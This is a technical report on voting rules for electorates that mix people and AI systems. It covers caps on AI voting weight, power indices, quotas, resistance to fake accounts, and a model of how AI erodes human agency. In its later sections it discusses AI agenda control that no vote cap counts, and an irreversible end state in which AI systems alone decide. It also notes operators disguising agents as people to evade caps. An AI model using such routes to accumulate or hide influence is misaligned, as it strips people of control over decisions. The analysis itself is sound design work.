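# Votes shared by humans and AI systems: limiting any one party's influence, and the equilibria that result

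## Votes shared by people and AI systems

Some organisations now count votes cast by AI systems. An AI system may hold its own seat on a board, vote in place of a shareholder or member, or own tokens that carry votes in an online organisation. Whoever designs such a vote must decide how much influence the AI systems, and the people and firms that run them, may have over the outcome. The concepts for this come from voting theory and game theory, but researchers developed both with human voters in mind and have proved very few results for electorates that include both people and AI systems.

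### An assembly of 100 votes

For example, an assembly might have 100 voters, of whom 80 are people and 20 are AI systems. Each voter has one vote, so each has a voting weight of 1. In a shareholders' meeting, a voter's weight would be the number of shares they hold. Everyone in the assembly votes, and a proposal passes with more than half of the votes, so it needs at least 51. The fraction of votes that a proposal needs is called the quota.

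A voter is decisive if changing their vote alone would change the outcome. In this assembly, that happens only when exactly 50 of the other 99 voters are in favour, because the voter's choice then determines whether the proposal gets 51 votes or 50.

If the 20 AI votes always go the same way, perhaps because one firm runs all 20 systems on the same instructions, they form a bloc. A proposal then needs the support of 31 of the 80 people if the bloc is in favour, and 51 if it is against. The bloc therefore decides the outcome whenever between 31 and 50 people are in favour. This range covers every close division among the people and many lopsided ones, so the bloc can carry a proposal that 49 of the 80 people oppose.

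A coalition is a set of voters who can choose their votes together. It is looser than a bloc because its members may vote together on one proposal and separately on the next. If the firm with 20 votes makes a deal with 31 people, their coalition can pass any proposal.

Game theorists call the stable outcomes of such a vote equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no voter can gain by being the only one to change their vote. Suppose a proposal passes by 60 votes to 40, with 40 people and all 20 AI systems in favour. If each AI system has a different owner, no owner can change the result alone, because one switched vote still leaves 59 in favour. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium even if all 20 owners want the proposal to fail. If a single firm controls all 20 votes and wants the proposal to fail, it can defeat the proposal by switching them together, which leaves only 40 in favour, so the same 100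 votes are not an equilibrium. To tell whether an outcome is stable, a designer therefore has to know who decides each vote. In this report, a party is the person, firm or operator that decides how a set of votes goes, however many accounts or AI agents cast them.

### Who stands behind an AI vote

Where an AI system has its own seat, the party is whoever controls the system's instructions. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's state fund presented a neural network called SKAI, which Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes as an independent member of the fund's board with voting rights. Yet SKAI runs on the fund's own servers and uses a model that belongs to the country's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына* (2026). The party behind its vote could be the fund's management or the ministry, and the title "independent" does not settle which.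 (The seat's legal standing is also in doubt. Kazakhstan's financial regulator replied to a shareholders' association that only a natural person may be a director, according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*.)

An AI system may instead act as a delegate, meaning a person or AI system that casts votes others have assigned to it. Such delegates could help in company voting. According to *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), a small shareholder's stake rarely justifies the hours needed to analyse the papers for a shareholders' meeting, so most don't take part and an unrepresentative few decide. In online organisations, users already assign voting power to agents programmed with particular preferences or ethical frameworks, according to *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025).

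Who counts as a party depends on whose preferences the agent applies. If 1,000 members each write their own instructions and the agent follows them, there are 1,000 parties, and the agent only casts their votes. If the agent applies its operator's policy to all 1,000 votes, the operator is one party with 1,000 votes. Many arrangements will probably fall between these two, because a member who writes two lines of instruction leaves most of the judgement to the model and whoever configured it.

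The third kind of AI voter owns its voting tokens. Such tokens matter most in a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), where members vote with blockchain tokens and software carries out their decisions. Fortune (2026) explains that members' influence depends on the share of tokens they own, so a DAO in which one holder has a majority may be a democracy in name only. Critics call this "decentralization theater". An AI agent with its own wallet can hold these tokens too. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 in which AI agents hold wallets and issue tokens to pay their own running costs.

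Usually a human or corporate principal holds the owner keys to an AI agent, sets its objective and takes the profit, and that principal is the party. The party is harder to identify when an agent generates its own keys inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer's hardware. Nobody, including the person who deployed the agent, can then extract the keys or sign in its place. The nearest thing to a party is whoever set the objective at the start. If that person deployed 200 agents with the same objective, it seems right to treat the agents as one party, even though nobody can redirect them any longer.

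Legal ownership will not always identify the party either. A draft Delaware bill, which awaits the legislature's return in January 2027, covers companies that an AI agent manages without directors or employees. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), such a company could own property in its own name. A human or another company would have to serve as its "member" and supply its capital, but the AI manager would operate autonomously. In effect, the member would own the votes without deciding how to cast them.

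*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a way to trace responsibility when AI agents act through a company. The company signs every action with a cryptographic key, and investigators can follow that key back through the chain of delegation to a master key and a human principal. For a vote, this would establish who authorised the ballot, but not whether two principals take orders from the same firm.

### The formal limit and the open problem

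Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, give the limit on AI voters a formal statement. Their survey covers AI agents on blockchains and lists a security property for each part of the system. For governance the property is "bounded influence":

$$\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{AI}} w(a,s) \;\le\; \tau \sum_{p \in \mathcal{A}_{all}} w(p,s)$$

Here $w(a,s)$ is the voting weight of participant $a$ when the blockchain is in state $s$, $\mathcal{A}_{AI}$ is the set of AI voters and $\mathcal{A}_{all}$ is the set of all participants. The AI share τ, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of total voting weight that all AI voters together may hold. The weights may come from tokens, from delegation, or from quadratic voting, in which each further vote on a question costs more than the last. The assembly above satisfies the condition for any τ of 0.2 or more.

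The condition compares AI weight with all the weight that exists, whether or not its holders vote. This matters in DAOs, where participation averages 6.3%, according to Cong and colleagues (cited by Xia and colleagues). If AI voters hold 20% of the weight and always vote, while people use only a fifth of their 80%, AI voters cast 20 of every 36 votes, a majority, even though the limit of τ = 0.2 is met.

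Xia and colleagues report that no current DAO enforces such a bound. They call bounded influence a "mechanism design objective", which only equilibrium analysis can evaluate, and distinguish it from rules that software can enforce directly, such as a ban on two agents sharing an identifier. If every account carried a reliable label, a program could compute the sum and compare it with τ, but voters would respond to the rule. An operator near the limit has a reason to pass its agents off as people or to pay human members for their votes, and the computed sum would stay below τ while the operator's influence over the outcome grew. Enforcement therefore requires reliable identity checks, which no current standard provides. Even an accurate sum does not ensure that outcomes reflect the preferences of human stakeholders, which is the rule's stated purpose. In the assembly of 100, a bloc with a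 20% share could still join with 31 of the 80 people to outvote the other 49.

Xia and colleagues ask under what conditions a DAO with both human and AI voters has a stable equilibrium, which they list as an open problem. They expect the two groups to differ in their information, their voting costs and how they choose their votes. They also ask how the information gap affects welfare, whether delegation worsens AI-driven concentration of power, and whether any voting rule can limit the share AI agents accumulate. Games among AI agents are harder to analyze, they note, because standard analysis assumes rational players with known aims, whereas AI agents learn their strategies, may pursue aims their operators did not intend, and can adapt as they go.

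*Propose or Vote* (Gersbach, 2025) contains one of the few equilibrium results with an explicit AI voter. The members of a society choose a point on a line, such as a tax rate, and each prefers points closer to their own ideal. Each member first decides whether to make a proposal or keep the right to vote on others' proposals. With an odd number of members, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member proposes, and the society adopts that member's ideal point. With an even number, there can be worse equilibria. In Gersbach's example, four members have ideal points at −4, −3, 3 and 4. If the two extreme members propose their own ideal points, the two moderates split their votes and a coin toss decides between −4 and 4. This is an equilibrium because no member gains by acting differently alone.

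Gersbach's remedy is to add an AI voter whenever the number of members is even. This voter is a machine whose ideal point is drawn at random from the line. The equilibrium with the median as sole proposer is then the only one, given some technical assumptions and a modified procedure in which proposals are put against one another in successive votes. However, the AI voter has no strategy, since it always votes and the draw sets its position.

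Even so, whoever controls the draw in the four-member example can choose between two quite different policies with a single vote in five. An AI voter placed to the left of −3 makes the member at −3 the median, and one placed to the right of 3 makes the member at 3 the median. A draw between those points would make the AI voter itself the median, although the rules never let it propose.

### A limit on AI voters and a limit on each party

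The condition of Xia and colleagues limits a class of voters, because it adds up the weight of all AI voters, whoever runs them. A party limit would instead add up the votes that one person, firm or operator decides, whether people or machines cast them. An electorate can meet one limit and exceed the other. The table applies two illustrative limits, one third for the class and 10% for each party, to four electorates of 100 votes.

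| Electorate | AI share | Largest party | Class limit | Party limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 people and 20 AI voters, each with its own operator | 20% | 1% | Met | Met |
| 70 people and one operator with 30 AI votes | 30% | 30% | Met | Broken |
| 40 people and 60 independent AI voters | 60% | 1% | Broken | Met |
| 70 people with one vote each and one person with 30 | 0% | 30% | Met | Broken |

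The operator with 30 AI votes is well short of a majority, but it is the dominant party in that assembly. It can pass a proposal with the support of 21 of the 70 people, while its opponents need 51 of the 70 to pass a proposal that the operator opposes. A class limit of one third permits this, and it also permits a human holder of 30 votes to have the same influence.

If the 60 AI voters are independent instead, no party decides more than one vote, so none dominates. But if 51 of the AI voters agree, they can pass a proposal that all 40 people oppose. Having different owners does not guarantee independence, because 60 AI voters with 60 different owners may still vote alike if they run on the same model, and a party limit would not account for that.

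A limit on the share of votes that AI systems hold as a class is meant to preserve human control. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) warns that if AI agents replace most human activity in DAOs, people may retain little control, and those who trust their agents too much may overlook changes that the agents have missed. The case for such a limit is weaker if AI systems have interests that deserve a say. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider digital minds whose claims to resources and influence might be stronger than any human's. On that view, a fixed limit would need a justification beyond the fact that the voters are machines.

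Another, more practical objection is that a strict class limit could exclude votes that express human preferences and admit some that do not. A vote cast by an AI delegate exactly as a member instructed adds to the AI share, while a ballot on which a member has copied a chatbot's recommendation does not.

A party limit, by contrast, is meant to prevent the concentration of power. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) raises the concern that influence will concentrate among those who control sophisticated agent systems. Xia and colleagues similarly worry that outcomes may come to reflect the preferences of a few model operators. Their condition does not prevent this, because it allows a single operator to hold the entire AI share. A designer who wants human control and dispersed power therefore needs both limits.

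The designer has to choose the purpose first, because it determines which votes to add together. The next step is to choose a measure of influence, because weight alone is misleading. In the assembly above, 20 votes in 100 settled every close vote. Only then should the designer write the quota and the caps into the voting rule and work out how voters will respond to them, including voters who coordinate, who know more than others or who can vote with little effort. Delegation, hidden accounts and bought votes can each change who the parties are, so the designer has to test the rule against them before adopting it and keep checking the votes afterwards. If 20 supposedly separate voters turn out to answer to one firm, the designer has to recount the parties and redo the calculation.

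## Choosing a measure of influence

Voting weight can be a poor guide to influence, although a cap on it is easy to write down and check. Suppose three voters hold 49, 49 and 2 votes and a proposal needs 51. Any two of them can pass a proposal and none can pass one alone, so the voter with 2% of the weight has a third of the power. (*Voting power*, a blog post about the US Electoral College, uses these numbers for three imaginary states.) If there are only two voters, with 51 and 49 votes, the first decides everything and the second has no influence. According to *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008), when there are two voters, either one has all the power or each has half, whatever the weights.

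A voter can hold votes without having any influence, as Luxembourg did on the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass. Because the other five countries all had even numbers of votes, their votes could never add up to 11, so Luxembourg's vote could never change an outcome, as Felsenthal and Machover note in *A Priori Voting Power* (2003).

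Such gaps between weight and power mostly disappear when there are many voters and none dominates. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) shows that power is then roughly proportional to weight. For the Electoral College, where weights ran from 3 to 54, the proportional estimate was within 10% for every state. Weight share may therefore be good enough for an organisation with thousands of small holders, but a board with seven seats, or a DAO with a few very large holders, needs a proper calculation of power.

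### The indices on one example

Suppose a foundation holds 50 votes in an online organisation, a company that runs AI agents holds 30 and a members' cooperative holds 20. Each votes as a single party, and a proposal needs 51 votes.

The British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed the first systematic measure of voting power in 1946. It is the probability that a voter is decisive if all the others vote by flipping fair coins, and it now also goes by the name "absolute Banzhaf index". With $n$ voters, the others can vote in $2^{n-1}$ equally likely ways. If voter $i$ is decisive in $s_i$ of them, then

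$$\psi_i = \frac{s_i}{2^{n-1}}$$

The company's two fellow voters can vote in four ways. The company is decisive only if the foundation votes yes and the cooperative votes no, so its probability of being decisive is 1/4. The same reasoning gives the cooperative 1/4. The foundation is decisive unless both of the others vote no, so its probability is 3/4.

The Banzhaf index, which the American jurist John Banzhaf introduced in 1965, divides each of these probabilities by their sum, so that the shares add up to 1:

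$$\beta_i = \frac{\psi_i}{\sum_j \psi_j}$$

The Shapley-Shubik index instead counts the orders in which the voters could join the yes side one at a time. A voter's index is the fraction of these orders in which that voter brings the yes votes up to the quota. The foundation does so in four of the six orders, and each of the others does so in one.

| Voter | Weight share | Probability of being decisive | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
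|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation (50 votes) | 50% | 0.75 | 60% | 67% |
| Company with AI agents (30) | 30% | 0.25 | 20% | 17% |
| Cooperative (20) | 20% | 0.25 | 20% | 17% |

The company has one and a half times the cooperative's weight but the same power. As long as the foundation keeps its 50 votes and the cooperative holds the remaining votes, the company has the same power with 1 vote as with 49. Lowering a cap on the company's weight from 49% to 10% would therefore not reduce its power.

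The Banzhaf index can compare the influence of voters under the same rule, but it can't show how their influence changes from one rule to another. Felsenthal and Machover give the example of three voters with one vote each. Each voter is decisive with probability 1/2 under majority rule and 1/4 under unanimity, yet the Banzhaf index is 1/3 in both cases. A designer who wants to know whether a new quota reduces an AI voter's influence should therefore use the probability that the voter is decisive.

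That probability also combines the power to stop proposals with the power to get them passed. The sociologist James Coleman separated the two in 1971. His measure of the power to prevent action is the probability that a voter is decisive given that the proposal passes, and his measure of the power to initiate action is the same probability given that the proposal fails. No proposal in the example can pass without the foundation, so the foundation's power to prevent action is 1. Its power to initiate action is 3/5. The company's figures are 1/3 and 1/5. A limit on the power to prevent action suits the worry that AI voters will obstruct decisions, and a limit on the power to initiate action suits the worry that they will push through decisions of their own.

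A bloc's probability of being decisive is not the sum of its members' probabilities. Under the 1958 rule, France, Germany and Belgium had probabilities of 5/16, 5/16 and 3/16, which sum to 0.8125, but Felsenthal and Machover calculate that the three countries voting as a bloc would have been decisive with probability 0.75. The condition of Xia and colleagues, which adds up the weights of all AI voters, therefore cannot be adapted by replacing the weights with probabilities of being decisive. The probability for the AI voters as a bloc has to be calculated separately.

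The Shapley-Shubik index is based on a different idea of power. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik treated a vote as a game in which the winning side shares a fixed prize, and their index estimates how much of the prize each voter can expect. Felsenthal and Machover call this "P-power" and distinguish it from "I-power", the ability to influence whether a proposal passes. They agree with Coleman's objection that most votes decide what a body will do and don't divide a prize among the winners. P-power also assumes that voters can make binding deals, but nobody can verify that a deal was kept when the ballot is secret. Votes on a blockchain are usually public, and some of them divide a treasury, so P-power probably suits certain DAO votes better than votes in a legislature. I-power is the relevant idea for a limit on who controls outcomes.

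Some experimental evidence supports using an index. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* describes an experiment in which people with blocks of votes traded support in supervised online chat rooms. Two standard indices reflected the power that each block gave its holder, but the size of the block did not.

### How often one voter in 101 is decisive

The probability of being decisive depends heavily on how the other voters behave. Take 101 voters with one vote each and a simple majority. A voter is decisive when exactly 50 of the other 100 vote yes. If all of them flip fair coins, there are $2^{100}$ equally likely ways for them to vote, and the probability is

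$$\binom{100}{50}\frac{1}{2^{100}} \approx 0.080$$

For large $n$ this is close to $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, so an electorate four times as large halves each voter's influence.

Now let each of the others vote yes with probability 0.55. A pattern with 50 yes votes and 50 no votes has probability $0.55^{50} \times 0.45^{50}$, and the result is

$$\binom{100}{50}(0.55)^{50}(0.45)^{50} \approx 0.048$$

The product of 0.55 and 0.45 is 0.2475, which is 99% of the 0.25 that fair coins give. Since 0.99 to the 50th power is 0.605, a slight lean towards yes removes about two fifths of the voter's influence. The exponent grows with the number of voters, so the lean soon removes nearly all of the influence.

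In both cases the voters are independent. Their support might instead rise and fall together from one proposal to the next. Suppose each proposal has its own probability $p$ that any given voter supports it, and $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Every number of yes votes from 0 to 100 is then equally likely, so the chance of exactly 50 is 1/101.

| How the others vote | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
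|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | 0.080 | 0.025 |
| Each votes yes with probability 0.55 | 0.048 | 0.0002 |
| Shared probability, different for each proposal | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The last row is also the Shapley-Shubik index. According to *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015), Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that the Banzhaf measure describes a voter's effect when the voters are independent, and the Shapley-Shubik index describes it when they are homogeneous in this way. Each index can therefore be read as a voter's probability of being decisive, under a different assumption about the other voters.

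The difference is largest for one big holder among many small ones, a common situation in DAOs. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) has an example in which a voter with 3,200 of 64,001 votes, or 5%, has a Banzhaf index close to 1. If everyone else has one vote and flips a coin, the small holders almost always divide so evenly that the 3,200 votes decide the outcome. The same voter's Shapley-Shubik index is only 5.3%. In a middle case, where the proportion of small holders in favour varies around one half with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the large holder decides the outcome about one time in five.

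Dennis Leech studied companies with a few large shareholders and many small ones, and found that the Banzhaf index matched expert judgement of the large shareholders' power much better than the Shapley-Shubik index did. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites his work as a reason to use the Banzhaf index for the International Monetary Fund. Leech's finding is evidence against relying on the Shapley-Shubik index for a dominant holder, but it rests on expert opinion about who runs a company, not on a count of the votes that the holder decided.

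Under each of these assumptions, influence means the effect of changing one vote while the others stay fixed. It does not include what someone could infer about the other votes from that one. If 60 AI voters run on the same model, an observer who sees one of their ballots may be able to predict the other 59, but that ballot did not cause the others.

### The dispute over coin flips

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, argue that the coin-flip assumption is false. If voters flipped coins, the typical percentage margin would shrink in proportion to $n^{-0.5}$, where $n$ is the number of voters, and would be about a tenth of a percentage point in an election with a million voters. They fitted a curve to the results of US presidential elections in each state from 1960 to 2000 and found an exponent of −0.16. Elections to state legislatures, to both houses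 of Congress and to national office in Europe also gave exponents closer to 0 than to −0.5. A voter's chance of being decisive therefore falls roughly as $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Their explanation is that voters move together. A recession or a scandal shifts opinion across a whole country, so the votes do not average out as independent coin flips would. To test this, they took presidential votes by congressional district, removed each year's national swing and shuffled the 435 districts among the states. In the shuffled data the exponent was −0.494, almost exactly what coin flips predict. This is strong evidence that the independence assumption is at fault. AI voters may well move together more than people do, since an update to one model could shift the votes of every system that runs on it, but the data contain no AI voters.

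Defenders of the indices reply that nobody meant them as forecasts. Felsenthal and Machover say that the indices measure only the power a voter gets from the rule itself, behind a "veil of ignorance" about who the voters are and what they want. In 1995 the European Union gave its four largest members 10 votes each. This made them equal under the rule, much as citizens are equal before the law, although their influence still differed because of diplomatic skill and political weight. Leech argues for counting every combination of votes once because every voter has the right to vote either way.

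Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should not depend on passing political preferences. But they point out that a model can treat all voters equally and still let their votes be correlated, which makes some combinations of votes more likely than others. Since correlation appeared in every electoral system they examined, they think an assessment of a constitution should allow for it.

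I-power under coin flips still seems a reasonable way to compare two draft rules before anyone knows who will hold the seats. But telling members that an AI operator will decide no more than one vote in fifty is a forecast, and I-power under coin flips is a bad basis for it. The designer needs past votes, or at least an explicit assumption about shared swings. The evidence against coin flips comes from public elections, most of them with thousands of voters or more, so it is weak evidence about a board of nine. Voting records also can't simply replace the indices when a designer sets the weights. Gelman and colleagues note in their 2002 paper that equalising the power voters actually had in the 2000 presidential election would have meant lowering New Mexico's weight, because the vote there was close, and perhaps raising it again later.

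### Every fixed rule has a decisive voter somewhere

Every voting rule lets a single voter, human or AI, change the outcome in at least some cases, unless the outcome is always the same or depends on chance.

To prove this, take any rule that turns a list of yes and no votes into "pass" or "fail" without using chance, and suppose that both results are possible. Then the proposal fails on some list $x$ and passes on some list $y$. If we change $x$ into $y$ one ballot at a time, the result must change from fail to pass at some step. Only one voter's ballot changed at that step, so that voter was decisive, given everyone else's votes at that step.

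The proof makes no assumption about who the voters are, how they choose or what weights they have, so it applies unchanged to a mixed electorate. The same argument shows that if the AI voters could change the result while all the human votes stayed fixed, then at least one AI voter is decisive in some situation. A fixed rule can therefore prevent every individual AI voter from ever being decisive only by ignoring the AI votes altogether.

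The promise that no agent can control the vote must therefore be weaker. It can limit average influence, for instance by guaranteeing that no AI voter is decisive with probability above 0.01 under a stated assumption about the other voters. This limit still allows situations in which one AI voter decides everything, provided they are rare enough.

The alternative is a rule that uses chance. Influence is then the amount by which a voter can shift the probability that the proposal passes, as Gelman and colleagues define it in their 2002 paper. Suppose a proposal always passes when everyone votes yes and never when everyone votes no. Switching all $n$ voters from no to yes, one at a time, raises the probability from 0 to 1, so at least one switch must raise it by $1/n$ or more. Drawing one ballot at random and following it achieves this minimum. In the assembly of 80 people and 20 AI systems,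 each AI system could then shift the probability by exactly 1 percentage point, whatever the others did, and all 20 together could shift it by 20 points. But a proposal with 99 supporters would fail one time in a hundred, and a proposal that only the 20 AI systems supported would pass one time in five, which few organisations would accept for an important decision.

### Measuring the human part in a decision

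The measures so far describe one voter at a time. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) describes groups instead. Its model, developed at the US research organisation RAND, is about AI systems entering human decision-making, so unlike the power indices it was designed for groups that include both humans and AI systems. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, and its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. (A decisive voter, by contrast, needs the others to be evenly divided.) A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

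Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and their composition. In the example with the foundation, the company and the cooperative, three of the eight possible groups can pass a proposal. Two of these are minimal, the foundation with the company and the foundation with the cooperative, and each has two parties. The foundation belongs to both minimal coalitions, while the company with its AI agents belongs to one.

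In the assembly of 100, every minimal coalition that can pass a proposal has 51 members, and at least 31 of them are people. If AI systems held 51 of the 100 seats, one of the minimal coalitions would contain no people. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes fields such as military applications and critical infrastructure.

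These metrics describe which groups could decide a vote, not how often they do. A coalition of 20 AI systems and 31 people counts the same as a coalition of 51 people, even if the AI systems and those 31 people never agree. The metrics therefore avoid the argument about coin flips, but they cannot replace a probability of being decisive.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. The table applies two of them, separately, to the assembly of 100, with majority rule throughout. In human disenfranchisement, automation removes people from the decision. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own, which changes who belongs to the decisive groups.

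| Assembly | AI share | Size of a minimal coalition | Fewest people it can include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 people and 20 AI systems | 20% | 51 | 31 of 80 |
| 40 people leave | 33% | 31 | 11 of 40 |
| 40 AI systems join instead | 43% | 71 | 11 of 80 |

Either change lets a proposal pass with only 11 human supporters. But minimal coalitions shrink in one case and grow in the other, so anyone who tracked only their size would miss one of the two changes.

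The third pathway is agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options that reach human decision-makers. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three, because people never learn of the options the AI left out. An AI system can do this without a vote, and its weight share and any index calculated from the ballots alone would then be zero.

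One way to measure the influence of an AI system that screens proposals is to treat the screening as part of the voting rule. Suppose the system decides which proposals go to a vote of 101 people, and a proposal passes if the system lists it and at least 51 people vote for it. If the system and the voters all decide by flipping fair coins, the system is decisive whenever a majority of the people would vote yes, which is half the time. A person is decisive only if the system lists the proposal and the other 100 people split evenly, which happens with probability 0.040. The system therefore has more than twelve times the influence of any voter, even though it has no vote. A limit on the AI share would not cover this influence, because τ counts only voting weight.

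The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. In a yes-or-no vote, a proposal then passes exactly when all members of that coalition support it, and nobody outside it can affect the result. The coalition might be one AI system or a fixed group of systems and people. It might also be the whole electorate, as it is when a rule requires unanimity. The end state is alarming only when the coalition is small or contains few people, so a designer also has to check the size and composition metrics.

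Moon and Boudreaux treat the end state as the point where change becomes irreversible, and Boudreaux gives three practical reasons in the interview. AI systems in control would have to choose to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to take over, and removing AI from many decision structures at once would be costly and complex. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess such effects when a new model comes out.

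A general theorem about voting rules supports part of this. Gafni (2025) studies bodies that can vote to replace their own voting rule and shows that, if voters' preferences are independent and unbiased, only a dictatorship would survive every such vote. An end state with one AI system in sole control would then be permanent unless the system chose to end it, while a controlling coalition of several members could still vote to adopt another rule. But Gafni's result, like the coin-flip indices, assumes independent voters, and a coalition of AI systems running on one model may behave much more like a single voter.

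## Writing the limit into the voting rule

A designer can limit influence by capping the combined weight of all AI voters, capping the weight of each party, raising the quota, requiring a separate majority among human voters, giving humans a veto, or letting one randomly drawn ballot decide. Most of the guarantees follow from arithmetic on two groups of votes, so they hold for humans and AI systems without further proof. The results on fake voters and random ballots come from general voting theory.

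### Capping weight

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HybridQuestion*, ran a vote in which people and AI agents chose the top scientific breakthroughs of 2025 and the top scientific questions for 2026. In the first round, 30 people at graduate-student level and 70 AI agents reduced 100 candidates to 30. Every vote had the same weight, so the AI share of the vote was 70%. Ten professors and 30 AI agents then reduced the 30 candidates to ten. In this round, each professor's vote counted seven times as much as an agent's, which lowered the AI share to 30%.

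That vote had many candidates and no quota, but the second round's weights are easy to apply to a yes-or-no proposal that needs 51 of the 100 votes. Three professors are enough to pass it if all the agents are in favour, and eight are needed if all the agents are against. The agents might well vote alike because they all ran on GPT-5, although each was assigned its own specialty. The weights matter most where people and agents disagree. Zhao and colleagues found that the two agreed closely on past breakthroughs but less on future questions, where the human experts put more value on practical matters such as evaluation standards.

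Fixed weights like these limit the AI share only while the number of agents stays the same. A more robust rule caps the AI voters' combined weight at $\tau H/(1-\tau)$, where $H$ is the people's combined weight, and then divides it equally among them. With 80 people and $\tau = 0.2$, the cap is 20 votes, so 60 AI systems would get a third of a vote each. An operator who adds more systems gains only at the expense of other AI voters.

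A cap on AI weight guarantees little on its own. If the cap τ is below the quota, AI voters need some human support to pass a proposal, but they may not need much.

Anyone who caps each party's share of the votes must also decide what happens to the excess votes. Suppose one operator holds 30 of 100 votes and the cap is 10%. If the excess votes are removed, cutting the operator to 10 votes still leaves it with 12.5% of the remaining 80. It can keep only 7 votes, which is about 9% of the remaining 77. Alternatively, the rule can cut the operator to 10 votes and still require 51 to pass a proposal, as if the other 20 votes existed. This raises the quota from 51% to about 64% of the votes that can be cast.

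If no party holds more than a fraction $c$ of the weight, at least $q/c$ parties must agree before a proposal reaches the quota $q$. With a cap of 10% and simple majority rule, that means at least six parties.

### Raising the quota

Suppose everyone votes and the AI voters hold their full share τ, so people hold the remaining $1-\tau$. Let $h$ be the fraction of the human weight in favour of a proposal. If all the AI voters back it, its total support is $\tau + h(1-\tau)$. It reaches the quota when

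$$h \ge \frac{q-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

If all the AI voters oppose it, its only support is $h(1-\tau)$, and it reaches the quota when

$$h \ge \frac{q}{1-\tau}$$

For an AI share of 20%, the two formulas give these levels of human support:

| Quota | Human support a proposal needs if all AI voters back it | If all AI voters oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 50% | 75% |
| Two thirds | 58.3% | 83.3% |

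These figures apply when a proposal passes with exactly the quota. If the rule requires more than half of the votes, the proposal needs one more vote, so in the assembly of 100 it needed 31 or 51 of the 80 people rather than 30 or 50.

The two columns always differ by $\tau/(1-\tau)$, which is 25 percentage points here. Within that range of human support, the AI voters decide the outcome if they vote as a bloc. Raising the quota moves the range upwards, but only a smaller AI share makes it narrower.

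A designer may want to guarantee that AI voters can never pass a proposal against a human majority. If more than half of the human weight is against, a proposal's total support is below $\tau + (1-\tau)/2$, which equals $(1+\tau)/2$. The guarantee therefore holds if

$$q \ge \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

The designer may also want to guarantee that AI voters can never block a proposal that all the people support. The people hold $1-\tau$ of the weight, so this holds if

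$$q \le 1-\tau$$

Both conditions can hold only if $(1+\tau)/2 \le 1-\tau$, or $\tau \le 1/3$. In the assembly of 100, any quota from 60% to 80% satisfies both. At an AI share of one third, the only quota that works is two thirds. Above one third, no quota works, and the designer has to choose between letting AI voters overrule a human majority and letting them block a unanimous human vote.

Unanimity is a lot to ask of people, so most designers will want to let a smaller human majority overcome the AI voters. If a fraction $s$ of the human weight should always be enough, the quota can be at most $s(1-\tau)$, and the largest AI share compatible with both guarantees falls to

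$$\tau = \frac{2s-1}{2s+1}$$

The cap is 20% if three quarters of the people should be able to overcome united AI opposition, and 14% if two thirds should. A cap near one third therefore protects people in principle, but they can overcome such opposition only if they agree almost completely.

The same formulas work for any single party, human or AI, if its share of the votes replaces τ and everyone else replaces the people. If a party has 10% of the votes, a quota of at least 55% prevents it from overruling a majority of the others, and a quota of at most 90% prevents it from blocking them when they are unanimous.

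A higher quota is practical because it treats every vote the same, so the organisation doesn't need to know which accounts belong to AI systems, only roughly what share of the votes they hold. Underestimating that share weakens the guarantee gradually. If the designer expects an AI share of 20% and sets the quota at 60%, but the true share is 30%, AI voters can pass a proposal with the support of 43% of the people instead of 50%.

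### The same threshold for fake voters

Researchers had already found the one-third limit for a related problem, an online vote in which some accounts are fake or duplicates. In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) suppose that a fraction σ of the voters are fake and the rest are genuine. They call a rule "safe" if the fake voters cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and "live" if the genuine voters can change it against the will of the fake ones.

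For a single proposal, they show that requiring more than $1/2 + \sigma/2$ of the votes is safe, and that any lower requirement is unsafe. This is the quota $(1+\tau)/2$ from above, with σ in place of τ. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, describe the rule equivalently as adding votes for the status quo and then using a simple majority. With 20 fakes among 100 voters, the rule adds 20 votes against the proposal, which cancel the fakes' votes if all the fakes vote in favour.

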